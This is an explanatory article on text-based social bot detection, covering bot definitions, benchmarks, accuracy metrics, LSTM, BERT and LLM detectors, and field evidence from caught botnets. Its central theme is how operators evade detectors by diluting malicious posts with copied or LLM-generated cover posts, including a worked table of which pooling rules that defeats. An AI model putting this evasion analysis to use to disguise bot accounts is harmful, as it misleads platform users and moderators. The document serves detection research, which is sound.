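# Text-based detection of social bots, and why mixing harmless posts with malicious ones weakens it

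## What social bots are and what a text-based detector is asked to decide

A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and usually poses as a person. Operators use social bots to spread spam and fraud, make politicians look more popular than they are, or push a political message. Since about 2010, computer scientists have built programs to detect these bots. One kind, the text-based detector, is a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes after training on labelled examples) that judges an account only from its posts and profile description.

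Bot operators can try to evade text-based detectors simply by surrounding a few malicious posts with many harmless ones, called cover posts. Some cover posts are copied from real people, and others are written by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new prose. How much this weakens a detector depends on what it was trained to find, and the research literature is less clear about that than one would expect.

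### A term without an agreed definition

In an often quoted definition, *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes a social bot as an algorithm that "automatically produces content and interacts with humans on social media" while trying to imitate, and possibly alter, their behaviour. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) collected eighteen academic definitions published since 2016. All of them include automation, but only some include imitation of humans. Several include malice, and one consists of little more than the words "malicious automated agents". Ng and Carley's own definition leaves out imitation and intent because the same software can be used for good or bad ends. For example, one bot in their data posted public health information about the coronavirus.

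Definitions of bots differ partly by discipline. Cresci (2020) notes in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* that computer scientists tend to define bots by technical traits such as activity level and degree of automation, while social scientists focus on their political consequences. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, trace the one-word "socialbot" to security researchers who meant an adversary with a fabricated identity, and the two-word "social bot" to a looser usage among social scientists. A literature review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), still reports that "bot" has no clear definition.

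Many bots are openly automated. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 accounts that users of the discussion site Reddit had identified as bots, most of them helpful. They acknowledge that covert bots probably delete their accounts too quickly to enter such a list. Reddit's official moderation bot alone has commented more than 600 million times.

Some accounts are part human and part software, and researchers call them cyborgs. *Exploring social bots* (2024) describes the threshold at which automation turns a person's account into a bot as hard to set. It settles for an account that is "automated enough" to post or interact, which doesn't resolve the question. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) checked 27 politicians whom a detection tool had wrongly flagged on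 Twitter (renamed X in 2023). One of them had linked her accounts so that her Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Few people would call her a bot, though software published some of her tweets.

### Three questions under one label

A detector may be asked whether software runs the account, whether the post is malicious, or whether a machine wrote the text. These questions have separate answers, but the literature often conflates them. This did little harm with early spam bots. An account that posted the same fraudulent link all day was automated and malicious, and its text plainly came from a template, so evidence on one question could answer all three.

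The benchmarks, the shared datasets on which researchers compare detectors, still carry that habit. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, define their task as finding bots "that pursue malicious goals". They then gave their annotators five signs of a bot:

- tweets that lack pertinence and originality
- highly automated activity
- links that promote phishing or commercial offers
- repeated identical tweets
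- irrelevant links

Under this scheme, a person who typed spam by hand could be labeled a bot. Verified accounts counted as human without further inspection, so a verified news feed run entirely by software would have been labeled human.

For the *TwiBot-22* benchmark (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022), seventeen researchers labelled 1,000 accounts as human, bot or not sure, with no option to record malice. Trained models and hand-written rules, some of which look for spam keywords, were combined to label the rest of the million accounts, and the resulting labels matched held-out expert labels 90.5% of the time. Yet *TwiBot-22* describes text-based methods as analysing tweets to "identify malicious intent", and *BotMoE* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes them as finding bots "through their malicious content".

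Some older datasets label accounts as bots without establishing that they are automated. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined the training data of Botometer, a widely used public tool that scores Twitter accounts. The largest group labeled as bots came from a study of spammy and promotional accounts, which were described there as "content polluters" but never as automated.

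A detector trained on accounts labelled "bot" or "human" learns whatever wording separates the two groups. That wording may be malicious, but it may also be repetitive or reflect a favourite topic. Accuracy on these labels does not test whether the detector has learned to recognise malice.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose an account poses as a keen gardener and publishes ten posts in a week. Software publishes nine of them, and the operator types in the other by hand.

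| Post | Content and origin | Did software publish it? | Is it malicious? | Did a machine write it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tomato seedlings, copied from a real user | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Grumble about a late train, generated | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Football remark, copied | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Link to a fake investment site, typed by the operator | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Soup recipe, generated | Yes | No | Yes |
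| 6 | Thanks to a neighbour, generated | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | Joke, copied | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | Comment on the weather, generated | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 | False notice that a polling station has closed, generated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Book recommendation, copied | Yes | No | No |

Software published nine of the ten posts, a language model wrote five, and two are malicious. A flawless machine-text detector, meaning a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, would flag the false polling notice and four harmless posts, but not the investment fraud. A flawless detector of malicious content would flag only posts 4 and 9. Both detectors would be correct at their own tasks, but a benchmark would still give the whole account a single label.

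Other combinations also occur among real accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted pro-Russian material under fabricated profiles. The accounts were deceptive, but people wrote the posts. On Reddit, Sun and colleagues found harmless automated accounts that used GPT-2, an early language model, to write posts and converse in forums set up for the purpose.

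### Posts, accounts and the malicious share

Post-level detection classifies a single post, while account-level detection combines many posts into one verdict on the account. Kudugunta and Ferrara (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection*, address both tasks, and at the post level they ask whether a bot or a human posted a given tweet. Working at the post level appealed to them because it provided far more labelled examples. Their 8,386 labelled accounts had posted 11,834,866 tweets, each of which could take the label of its account.

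That rule would label all ten posts in the invented timeline as bot posts, including cover posts such as the one about tomato seedlings. The gardener who first wrote that post may be in the same dataset as a human, so the same text would appear under both labels. A classifier that reads only the text cannot label both copies correctly.

The malicious share, ε, is the fraction of an account's posts that serve its malicious purpose. With *m* malicious posts among *n*, ε = *m*/*n*, so the invented account has ε = 2/10 = 0.2. If it published thirty more harmless posts as cover, ε would fall to 2/40 = 0.05, though readers would have seen the same amount of fraud.

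A copied cover post was written by a real person, so a machine-text detector has nothing to find in it, but a search might turn up the original. A generated post has no original, but its style might give it away. Cresci reported in 2020 that newer bots "intersperse few malicious messages with many neutral ones", and Feng and colleagues, in the TwiBot-22 paper, describe the neutral ones as tweets stolen from genuine users. Generating cover posts has since become easier than copying them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, describe bots driven by language models that adapt both their wording and their behaviour to pass as human. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) contrasts such bots with traditional ones, which followed fixed scripts.

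Text is only one source of evidence. A metadata-based detector uses facts such as an account's age, its follower count and how complete its profile is. A graph-based detector also uses whom the account follows or interacts with.

### Counting mistakes when bots are rare

In TwiBot-22, 139,943 of the million accounts are bots, or about 14%. At that rate, 1,000 accounts would include about 140 bots. Suppose a detector flags 150 of those 1,000 accounts.

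| | Bots (140) | Humans (860) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged as bots (150) | 70 | 80 |
| Passed as human (850) | 70 | 780 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which here is (70 + 780)/1,000, or 85%. A program that calls every account human would score higher, at 86%, without finding any bots.

The 80 humans among the flagged accounts are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of all humans that the detector flags, here 9.3%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 70/150 or 47%. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, here 70/140 or 50%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.48. The program that calls everyone human gets an F1 of 0.

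AUC is calculated from the detector's scores without a threshold. It is the chance that a random bot scores higher than a random human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two bots score 0.9 and 0.4 and three humans score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bot scores higher in five of the six bot-human pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Accuracy and F1 can differ widely in published results. Feng and colleagues tested EvolveBot, a detector from 2013, on both of their benchmarks. On TwiBot-20, where bots slightly outnumber humans among the labelled accounts, it reached 65.8% accuracy and an F1 of 0.70. On TwiBot-22, its accuracy was higher, at 71.1%, but its F1 was only 0.14. *The Botization of Science?* (2023), a study of bots that tweet about research, compared several rules for classifying an account as a bot. A bot score threshold of 0.5 gave 91.7% accuracy and an F1 of 0.75.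 Also requiring more than six retweets lowered accuracy by five points and F1 to 0.19.

Precision depends on how common bots are, even when the detector itself does not change. Write π for the proportion of bots, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

For the detector above, *r* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.093. Its precision is 84% if half of all accounts are bots, 47% if 14% are, and about 5% if 1% are. In the last case, it wrongly flags about 18 people for every bot it catches.

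Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured this effect on Botometer, using accounts that should have been easy to classify: mostly self-declared bots and elected politicians, plus a hand-labelled set that Botometer's makers had used in training. The AUC was 0.85. It stayed at 0.85 when they resampled the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, an estimate for Twitter as a whole, because AUC compares one bot with one human at a time and so doesn't depend on the proportion of each. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on that proportion, and it fell from 0.77 to 0.50. At a strict threshold from an earlier study, 41% of the flagged accounts were human and the tool missed about 80% of the bots.

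Nobody knows what proportion of accounts are bots. Varol and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts and warned that the figure depends heavily on what counts as a bot. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) found bot-like scores for nearly 20% of 40 million accounts active on a single day. Both figures come from running a detector and counting the accounts that score above a threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil object that this is circular, because choosing the threshold amounts to assuming the proportion of bots one set out to measure. They repeated a study that had found 9.9% bots among the followers of German parties in 2017. Using the same tool and threshold twenty months later, they got 51.8%.

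Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected hundreds of flagged accounts by hand, from that study and others, and found no social bots. Their strict definition requires automation, malice and a human disguise together, but most of the accounts showed no trace of automation either. This is strong evidence of false positives but weaker evidence that social bots are absent, because people are poor at spotting well-disguised ones. In an experiment that Cresci reports, hundreds of tech-savvy users recognised older bots 91% of the time and newer ones only 24%.

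## How detectors turn posts into a verdict on an account

Text-based detectors did much better than those volunteers, at least on the kinds of bot they were trained to find. A detector has to turn the words of a post into numbers that a classifier can use. Successive designs have done this with word embeddings, recurrent networks and pretrained language models. The detector also has to combine an account's posts into one verdict. Cover posts do most of their damage at this step, which the early papers describe only briefly or leave out.

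### From words to numbers

The fourth post from the invented gardener's account links to a fake investment site. It might read "Made 900 dollars this WEEK!! See how", followed by the link.

The detector that Kudugunta and Ferrara built in 2018 first simplifies the text of each post. It replaces links, numbers, hashtags and mentions of other users with a general marker for each type. It also puts every word in lower case and adds a marker after words that were in all capitals. This gives the network fewer distinct symbols to learn, but it removes each link's destination, so a link to a fraudulent site and a link to a soup recipe become the same symbol. The detectors in *Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks* (Wei and Nguyen, 2020) and *BotTriNet* (Wu, Ye and Man, 2023) replace links in the same way.

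Next, the detector looks up a word embedding for each word and marker. A word embedding is a list of numbers standing for a word, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. Kudugunta and Ferrara and Wei and Nguyen all used GloVe (short for Global Vectors), a ready-made set of embeddings that its makers had calculated from two billion tweets. GloVe begins with a count, X_ij, of how often word *j* appears near word *i*. It gives word *i* a vector *w_i* and its neighbour *j* a vector *u_j*, and adjusts both, along with two constants, until

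*w_i* · *u_j* + *b_i* + *c_j* ≈ log X_ij

Words that appear in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors. Differences between vectors can also carry meaning. In Wei and Nguyen's example, "cat" minus "kitten" is close to "dog" minus "puppy".

GloVe assigns each word one vector regardless of context, so "made" has the same vector in "made 900 dollars" as in "made soup". In Wei and Nguyen's system, all words outside the vocabulary also share a single vector, which makes an unusual surname indistinguishable from a misspelt brand name.

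### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network takes the vectors one at a time and updates a hidden state after each word:

*h_t* = *g*(*U x_t* + *W h_{t−1}*)

Here *x_t* is the vector of the current word, *h_{t−1}* is the state left by the previous words, *U* and *W* are weights that training adjusts, and *g* is a fixed non-linear function. In a plain network of this kind the influence of early words fades quickly. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1:

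*c_t* = *f_t c_{t−1}* + *i_t z_t*

The forget gate *f_t* sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate *i_t* sets how much of the new candidate value *z_t* enters. Suppose a cell holds 0.8 after the word "dollars". If the next word, "this", produces a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.1 and a candidate of −0.5, the cell's new value is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67, so most of what "dollars" contributed remains when the network reaches "See how".

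In Kudugunta and Ferrara's design, the network's state after a tweet's last word is a list of 32 numbers. Two more layers turn this list into a verdict on whether a bot posted the tweet. The network then resets its state, so it can learn patterns within a tweet but not across tweets.

Kudugunta and Ferrara trained their network on the genuine accounts and three groups of social spambots in Cresci-2017, a dataset of Twitter accounts that Cresci and colleagues had published the year before. Each example was a single tweet, and the network reached 95.53% accuracy from the text alone. Humans had written 8.4 million of the 11.8 million tweets, so labeling every tweet as human would have been about 71% accurate.

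Their full model, the "contextual LSTM", also took in each tweet's numbers of retweets, replies, favourites, hashtags, links and mentions. It attached these six counts to the 32 numbers before the final layers, and accuracy rose to 96.33%. The counts alone had given at most 80%, or 92% after Kudugunta and Ferrara rebalanced the data with artificial examples. On this dataset, most of the evidence came from the wording.

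These figures were striking for 2018, but Kudugunta and Ferrara do not say how they divided the tweets between training and testing. The accounts had posted about 1,400 tweets each on average, so a random division would have put tweets from nearly every account in both sets. The network could then have scored well by recognising the habits of accounts it had seen in training, which is easier than classifying new ones.

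The paper's highest figure, 99.81% accuracy on whole accounts, comes from a standard classifier that uses no text, only ten profile facts such as the follower count and whether the account is verified. Cover posts would affect that classifier only by raising the account's total number of posts. The figure was also obtained after a resampling step that generates extra examples of the rarer class and deletes examples whose nearest neighbours carry the opposite label. If that step was applied to the test data, it removed some of the hardest cases.

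Wei and Nguyen used no profile or network data. Their model has three stacked bidirectional layers. In each layer, one LSTM processes the words from left to right and another from right to left, and their two states together represent each word in the context of the words before and after it. In the investment post, the state at "made" could therefore reflect both "dollars" and the link at the end.

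The network was tested on two balanced sets from Cresci-2017. One combined 991 accounts that retweeted an Italian political candidate with as many human accounts, and the other combined 464 accounts that advertised products on Amazon with as many human accounts. Accuracy was 96.1% on the first set and 92.9% on the second. The first figure looks slightly high, because the network's reported success rates on bots and humans, 97.6% and 93.5%, average to 95.6%. Human annotators had found 8% of the political retweeters and 51% of the Amazon advertisers, while the network found 97.6% and 91.9%. An older method that compares the sequences of actions accounts perform, and needs no labels, did slightly better than the network on the first set and equally well on the second.

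It is less clear whether Wei and Nguyen classified tweets or users. They write that their approach looks for spam tweets rather than spam accounts, and suggest that spammers could be found by picking out users who have written many such tweets. Yet they define accuracy as the share of users classified correctly, and they never give the rule that turned the network's output on tweets into a verdict on a user. That rule could matter more than anything in the network's three layers when an account mixes harmless posts with malicious ones.

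### Pretrained language models

An LSTM trained on bot data starts with only word embeddings and has to learn from that data how words combine into sentences. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has already learned much of this by predicting hidden words from the remaining ones in a large body of general text. Researchers can then adapt it to a task with comparatively few labelled examples.

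BERT's standard version has twelve layers. Each layer replaces a word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in the input, and the weights depend on the words themselves. By the last layer, "made" has a different vector beside "dollars" than beside "soup". BERT also splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so a misspelt brand name doesn't share a vector with every other rare word. A marker at the start of the input collects information from the whole text, and its final vector of 768 numbers can serve as a summary.

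A simple classifier can then work on this summary. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the vector *v* by a learned weight, adds them up and squeezes the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*v* + *b*))

*Are You Human?* (Dukić, Keča and Stipić, 2020) describes a Twitter bot detector built on BERT embeddings. Adding other features to the embeddings improved the detector, and logistic regression outperformed a deep neural network. The same was true when the method was used to predict a user's gender. One plausible explanation is that the pretrained embeddings already captured most of the useful information, so a more complex classifier had little to add.

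Cimino and dell'Orletta (2019) tested three ways of telling bots from humans: a classifier with handcrafted linguistic features, a recurrent network and an adaptation of BERT. BERT did not perform best in these in-house tests, and they entered the recurrent network in a competition, where it reached 90.83% accuracy on English accounts.

That competition was PAN's *Bots and Gender Profiling 2019* (2019). The organisers supplied 100 tweets for each account, with one label for all of them, so even a good model of single posts needed a way to combine its results into a verdict on the account.

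### From many posts to one verdict

Pooling means combining the vectors or scores of many posts into one for the account. The simplest approach avoids pooling by joining the posts into a single text before any model processes them. *Social media bot detection with deep learning methods* (Hayawi, Saha and colleagues, 2023), a review of forty deep-learning studies, describes one system that turned all of an account's tweets into one long document. A model that receives the posts together can in principle compare them. But the language model BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which is enough for a few dozen tweets but far too few for a timeline of a thousand.

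Dukić and Sović Kržić (2021), in *Detection of Hate Speech Spreaders with BERT*, worked around this limit in a neighbouring task, detecting people who spread hate speech. They joined each author's 200 tweets in groups of twenty, making ten texts of about 250 words, and cut each text off at 300 tokens. BERT and logistic regression classified each text, and a vote among the ten decided the author's label. Of the vote thresholds they tried (30%, 50% and 70%), 50% worked best. The system reached 75% accuracy on 100 test authors.

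Dukić and Sović Kržić point out that a person who spreads hate speech may write many posts that contain none. They nevertheless gave every group of twenty posts its author's label in training, so the model learned to associate some harmless text with hate speech. Harmless posts used as cover would cause the same problem in bot detection.

Other systems average. Wu and colleagues do it twice: the mean of a tweet's word vectors represents the tweet, and the mean of the tweet vectors represents the account. For *n* posts with vectors *v_1* to *v_n*, the account's vector is

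*v* = (*v_1* + … + *v_n*) / *n*

If the final classifier is linear, its score for this average equals the average of its scores for the individual posts, so each cover post counts as much as each malicious one. Wu and colleagues feed the average to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Because a random forest is not linear, the equality no longer holds exactly, but the average still gives every post equal weight.

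Wu and colleagues' experiments on Cresci-2017 include a version that uses only plain averaging. It reached 99.4% accuracy on a group of bots with an average of 1,625 tweets each, but only 83.5% on a group with an average of 61. They conclude that bots with little content are naturally harder to detect. However, accuracy was even lower, at 81.0%, for bots with 124 tweets, and the groups also posted different things. Still, a long timeline clearly can help a detector when most posts carry some trace of the bot, because averaging then cancels out the quirks of single posts. Cover posts also lengthen the timeline, but those without such a trace add no evidence.

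To improve on plain averaging, Wu and colleagues train a small network, *f*, to rearrange the tweet vectors first. Training repeatedly picks three items: an anchor *a*, which is the average of one account's tweets; a tweet *p* from the same account; and a tweet *q* from an account with the opposite label. It then reduces the loss

max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *q*) + 0.5)

where *d* is the distance between two vectors after *f* has moved them. If the account's own tweet lies 0.6 from the anchor and the other tweet lies 0.9 away, the loss is 0.2, and training pushes the tweets apart until the gap is at least 0.5. This raised accuracy to 95.6% on the bots with 124 tweets and to 93.1% on those with 61.

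Cover posts copied from human users would create conflicts in training, which would pull the same tweet about tomato seedlings towards the bot's average in one case and its human author's average in another.

Another option is to add a second network that processes the sequence of posts, just as the first processes the words in each post. Cimino and dell'Orletta's entry used this design, with recurrent layers at both levels. It fits their view that a bot's posts share a pattern of vocabulary and style. Posts copied from many different people would make that pattern less clear.

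Attention over posts replaces the equal weights of an average with learned ones. The model gives each post an importance score *s_i*, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

*a_i* = e^*s_i* / (e^*s_1* + … + e^*s_n*),  *v* = *a_1 v_1* + … + *a_n v_n*

A single high-scoring post can dominate the verdict on an account, even if it is one among many. *BotArtist* (Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues, 2023) lists attention among the techniques that text-based detectors have used. A detector can also take the highest score of any single post and ignore the rest.

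These rules can give very different results for the gardener's account. Suppose a post-level classifier gives the investment link a score of 0.95, the false polling notice 0.60 and each of the eight cover posts 0.10, while an attention model gives them importance scores of 4, 2 and 0 respectively. The last column adds thirty more cover posts with the same scores as the first eight.

| Rule | 10 posts | 40 posts |
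| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Share of posts scoring above 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of one half, averaging and majority voting classify the account as human even before the extra posts are added. Attention still flags it after they are added, but by a smaller margin, because each extra post takes a little of the total weight even when its importance score is 0. The highest post score does not change, but relying on it means one odd post can get a person flagged as a bot, and people who post a lot have more chances to write one.

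All these numbers apply only if the classifier scores the cover posts as human. If a language model wrote them and the classifier gave each a score of 0.7 because of its style, every rule in the table would flag the account, however many more such posts it published. Cover posts therefore hide a bot only from detectors that cannot tell them from human posts.

In 2018, Kudugunta and Ferrara suggested that finding many bot-like tweets from one account with their tweet-level detector could expose bots that mix such tweets with human-written ones or retweets. This amounts to a voting rule, though they did not test it. The training data would also have complicated such a rule, because each tweet inherited its account's label.

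### Large language models as detectors

More recent systems use a large language model to make the judgement directly. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-based detector of this kind. For each of the account's posts, a search program finds similar posts in the labelled training data. The prompt includes these examples, sixteen by default, with their labels, and the model labels the new post. The account then gets the label that most of its posts received.

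Even if the model is new, its pooling rule, a majority vote, is one of the oldest available. A bot could be classified as human if fewer than half of its posts are malicious and its cover posts pass as human. The search for examples may not help, because the closest matches to a copied remark about football are likely to be other remarks about football, many of them by people.

Working from posts alone, ChatGPT reached only 56.6% accuracy on the TwiBot-20 benchmark when prompted, and 76.7% after Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 1,000 labelled accounts. The models of 2026 are far stronger than that version of ChatGPT, so the first figure is a poor guide to what prompting can do today. Feng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped because a model has to adapt to the nuances of bots. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model the conventions of one dataset, in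 which annotators had looked for things like irrelevant links and unoriginal tweets. Probably both happened, and accuracy on the same benchmark can't show how much each contributed.

A language model with a long enough input can also take an entire timeline in one prompt. It needs no separate pooling rule because its attention links every post with every other, so it can detect repetition between posts or a sudden change of subject, such as from gardening to investments. The verdict would still depend heavily on the question. Asking whether software runs the account invites a judgement of the whole timeline, whereas the number of harmless posts matters less if the question is whether any post is fraudulent.

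### What the wording can reveal

Topic is often the easiest difference in wording for a detector to learn from labelled accounts. The political bots in Wei and Nguyen's first test set all retweeted one candidate, so a network could do well by learning that campaign's vocabulary, which sincere supporters would also use. Rangel and Rosso (2019), the organisers of the PAN competition, set out to show in *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* that bots are harder to identify when they do more than retweet news from a single domain.

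Wei and Nguyen compared the most frequent words of the Amazon bots and the human accounts. The bots favoured promotional words such as "awesome" and "fascinating", while the humans used "love", "happy birthday", "haha", "lol" and "thank". A network trained on these accounts can learn to associate friendly small talk with humans as easily as sales talk with bots. The gardener's message of thanks to a neighbour would then lower the account's score.

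Links and hashtags are another cue. Wei and Nguyen read 100 random tweets from the Amazon bots and found links to outside pages in most of them, while the human accounts seldom posted any. Detectors can pick up this difference from the markers in the text or from simple counts. Hayawi and colleagues list the numbers of hashtags, links, mentions, punctuation marks and interjections among the features that deep-learning detectors use. But because the detectors described above replace every link with the same marker, they can't learn which links are suspicious, only that links in general are.

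Repetition is a strong sign of crude automation, but many designs cannot detect it. Kudugunta and Ferrara's network clears its memory after each tweet, so it cannot compare one tweet with another. Averaging also loses repetition, because ten copies of a post have the same average as one. To detect repetition, a model must receive several posts together or compare them explicitly.

Writing style can also reveal a bot. Older bots often filled in templates, and language models may have subtler habits of phrasing. A detector can learn those habits only if the bots in its training data had them. The Cresci-2017 dataset predates GPT-2 by about two years, so a detector can't learn from it how such a model writes.

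Researchers have looked for cues that depend less on the subject of a post. *Bert Model for Social Media Bot Detection* uses BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets and gives the result to a bot detector as a topic-independent feature. The detector reached 94% accuracy on Cresci's data. However, a fraudulent post and a birthday greeting can both be cheerful, and sentiment alone does not distinguish them.

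These cues are not the same as intent. Wu and colleagues write that text-based detection relies on the assumption that bots' text "tends to contain attack intentions", but their method measures only which words occur in an account's posts. The gardener's ninth post, for example, is a false notice that a polling station has closed. A true notice could use exactly the same words. The post is harmful because it is false, which a classifier cannot check from the wording. The fraud in the investment post is on the linked page, and the first processing step removed the link.

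A detector that has learned a campaign's topics and phrasing should do well on that campaign and badly on the next. Shevtsov and colleagues report this pattern for embedding-based models, which fit their training data almost perfectly but generalise poorly and need frequent retraining. They built BotArtist on profile data alone, partly because text-based features became unstable when the period or the topic of discussion changed.

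## What real botnets have been seen to post

Bots can get past a text-based detector by changing the subject or by publishing harmless cover posts. Papers on bot detection tend to mention cover posts as a known habit. The field evidence comes from a handful of caught botnets, most of which published harmless posts. Hardly anyone has counted these posts, and they came from more varied sources than papers usually describe.

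### The origin of the claim

The claim goes back at least to 2011, when Yang, Harkreader and Gu, in *Die Free or Live Hard?*, described four tactics that Twitter spammers used to evade detectors: gaining followers, posting more often, rewording the same message, and mixing normal tweets with malicious ones. Many detectors of the time relied on features such as the share of an account's tweets that contained a link, which extra harmless tweets lower. Yang and colleagues suggested that spammers might write the normal tweets by hand, take them from arbitrary users or make them from meaningless words.

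Their data covered 485,721 accounts and 14.4 million tweets, with up to 40 recent tweets per account. They checked the links against a Google blacklist and opened them in a browser on a virtual machine to see whether the pages tampered with the machine. A tweet with at least one malicious link counted as spam. They inspected by hand the accounts where more than 10% of the collected tweets were spam, which left 2,060 spammers.

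They then ran existing detectors on these accounts and looked at the spammers that the detectors missed. In the 2013 extended version, *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, the best of four detectors missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst missed about 40%. They report that "some of them" posted harmless tweets to dilute their spam, but they don't give a count. Their one example is an account that placed a line by the American football coach Vince Lombardi, "Winning isn't everything, but wanting to win is", between links to phishing and scam sites. Their plots also show that the missed spammers had posted more tweets than spammers in general, which could result from mixing or from posting more spam.

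The 10% rule kept the study from examining accounts that posted little spam. With 40 tweets per account, an account needed at least five spam tweets to pass. The browser test alone found 9,634 accounts with at least one malicious link, but only 2,933 accounts passed the rule, so it excluded at least 6,700. Many of these were probably false alarms or ordinary users who had shared a bad link. Others may have been the spammers who mixed in the most harmless posts. The rule would also have excluded the invented gardener's account, which had two malicious posts among forty.

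Yang and colleagues also gave an economic reason to expect mixing. Suppose a detector flags every account whose share of tweets with links exceeds a threshold *T*. A spammer who wants to post *m* malicious links must then publish about *m*/*T* tweets in all. If *c* is the cost of posting one tweet and *p* the profit from one malicious tweet, the robustness of the feature is

*R* = (*m*/*T*) × *c* − *m* × *p*

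With *T* = 0.1, twenty malicious links require 200 tweets. If a tweet costs a tenth of a cent to post and a malicious one earns five cents, *R* is 20 cents in costs minus a dollar in earnings, so evasion is easily profitable. Yang and colleagues rated this feature as weak because software makes *c* tiny. The calculation gives spammers a reason to mix in harmless tweets, but it doesn't measure how many do.

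Cresci's 2020 survey credits Yang and colleagues with the first evidence that bots evolve. It divides bots into three waves: crude accounts until about 2011, more credible ones like those Yang and colleagues studied, and carefully engineered ones from 2016. The survey's often repeated line about a few malicious messages among many neutral ones comes from the caption to a picture of example profiles and describes the newest bots. Yang and colleagues had already reported this tactic in the second wave, so the caption dates it rather late.

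The same caption mentions stolen names and profile pictures but gives no source for the neutral messages. A reader could easily conflate the two and conclude that the tweets were stolen. The TwiBot-22 paper describes them that way, though Feng and colleagues may have had other grounds for it.

### Quotations, songs and retweets

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) provide more direct evidence on the newer bots in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*. They collected three groups of Twitter accounts and checked them by hand. These accounts are the social spambots in the Cresci-2017 dataset.

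The first group, the political retweeters, promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome whose campaign had hired a marketing firm. The accounts used stolen photographs and invented biographies, and had thousands of followers. They posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations from famous people, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted it within minutes. Dozens of real people tried to talk to them, usually by replying to a quotation.

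The second group had 3,457 accounts and promoted a phone app for hiring artists. The "vast majority" of its tweets were harmless, but occasionally one addressed a real user and recommended the paid version of the app. The third group, the Amazon advertisers, mixed its advertisements with harmless tweets.

Some of the harmless posts were copied from songs and well-known sayings. Cresci and colleagues also mention retweets of genuine tweets, which carry the original author's name. They don't describe any bots that passed off an ordinary user's tweets as their own.

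They do not report what share of any group's tweets was malicious. The share must have been well under half for the app promoters, but it may have been high for the Amazon group, because most of the tweets that Wei and Nguyen sampled from that group contained links. A detector trained on the whole dataset is therefore trained with one label for bots that posted mostly harmless tweets and bots that may have posted few.

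Old and new bots also differ less in age than the idea of waves suggests. The accounts in the three new groups were created, on average, in 2012, 2014 and 2011. Two of the groups that Cresci and colleagues call "traditional" spambots, which repeatedly posted scam links and job offers, date from 2014 and 2013.

### What human judges and Twitter missed

Cresci and colleagues asked 247 crowdsourcing workers to classify 4,428 accounts as spambots or genuine. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority decided its label. These labels were correct for 91% of the older bots and 24% of the newer ones.

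The 91% is probably too high. Workers' answers counted only if they got more than 70% of a set of test questions right, and those questions covered traditional spambots, genuine accounts and accounts that were no longer accessible. The test screened out people who could not recognise older bots but included no newer ones, so the gap between the two figures is partly due to the study's design.

The 24% is also an average that combines very different rates. The workers flagged 51% of the Amazon advertisers but only 8% of the political retweeters. They also mistook 8% of genuine accounts for spambots, so they flagged the political bots about as often as real people. Cover posts may have contributed to the difference, but the two groups' malicious posts also differed. Sincere supporters retweet candidates too, while a stream of product links looks like advertising whatever else the account posts.

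Cresci's survey reports that Twitter removed 5% of newer bots and 60% of older ones, but the rate varied widely among the older groups. In the underlying data, Twitter had suspended 4.6%, 3.8% and none of the accounts in the three newer groups. Among the older accounts, it had suspended 99% of 100 that posted scam links, 8.6% of 1,000 spammers from the data of Yang and colleagues, and 73.5% of 3,351 fake followers that the researchers had bought.

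The 60% figure comes from pooling all three older groups, and most accounts in that pool are fake followers. Fake followers needed to post almost nothing to raise someone's follower count, so their removal is weak evidence about cover posts. Without them the figure is 17%. The accounts from Yang and colleagues are the most relevant comparison, because that data already included spammers that mixed in normal tweets. Twitter suspended few of those either.

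### Novels as cover, and a botnet without any

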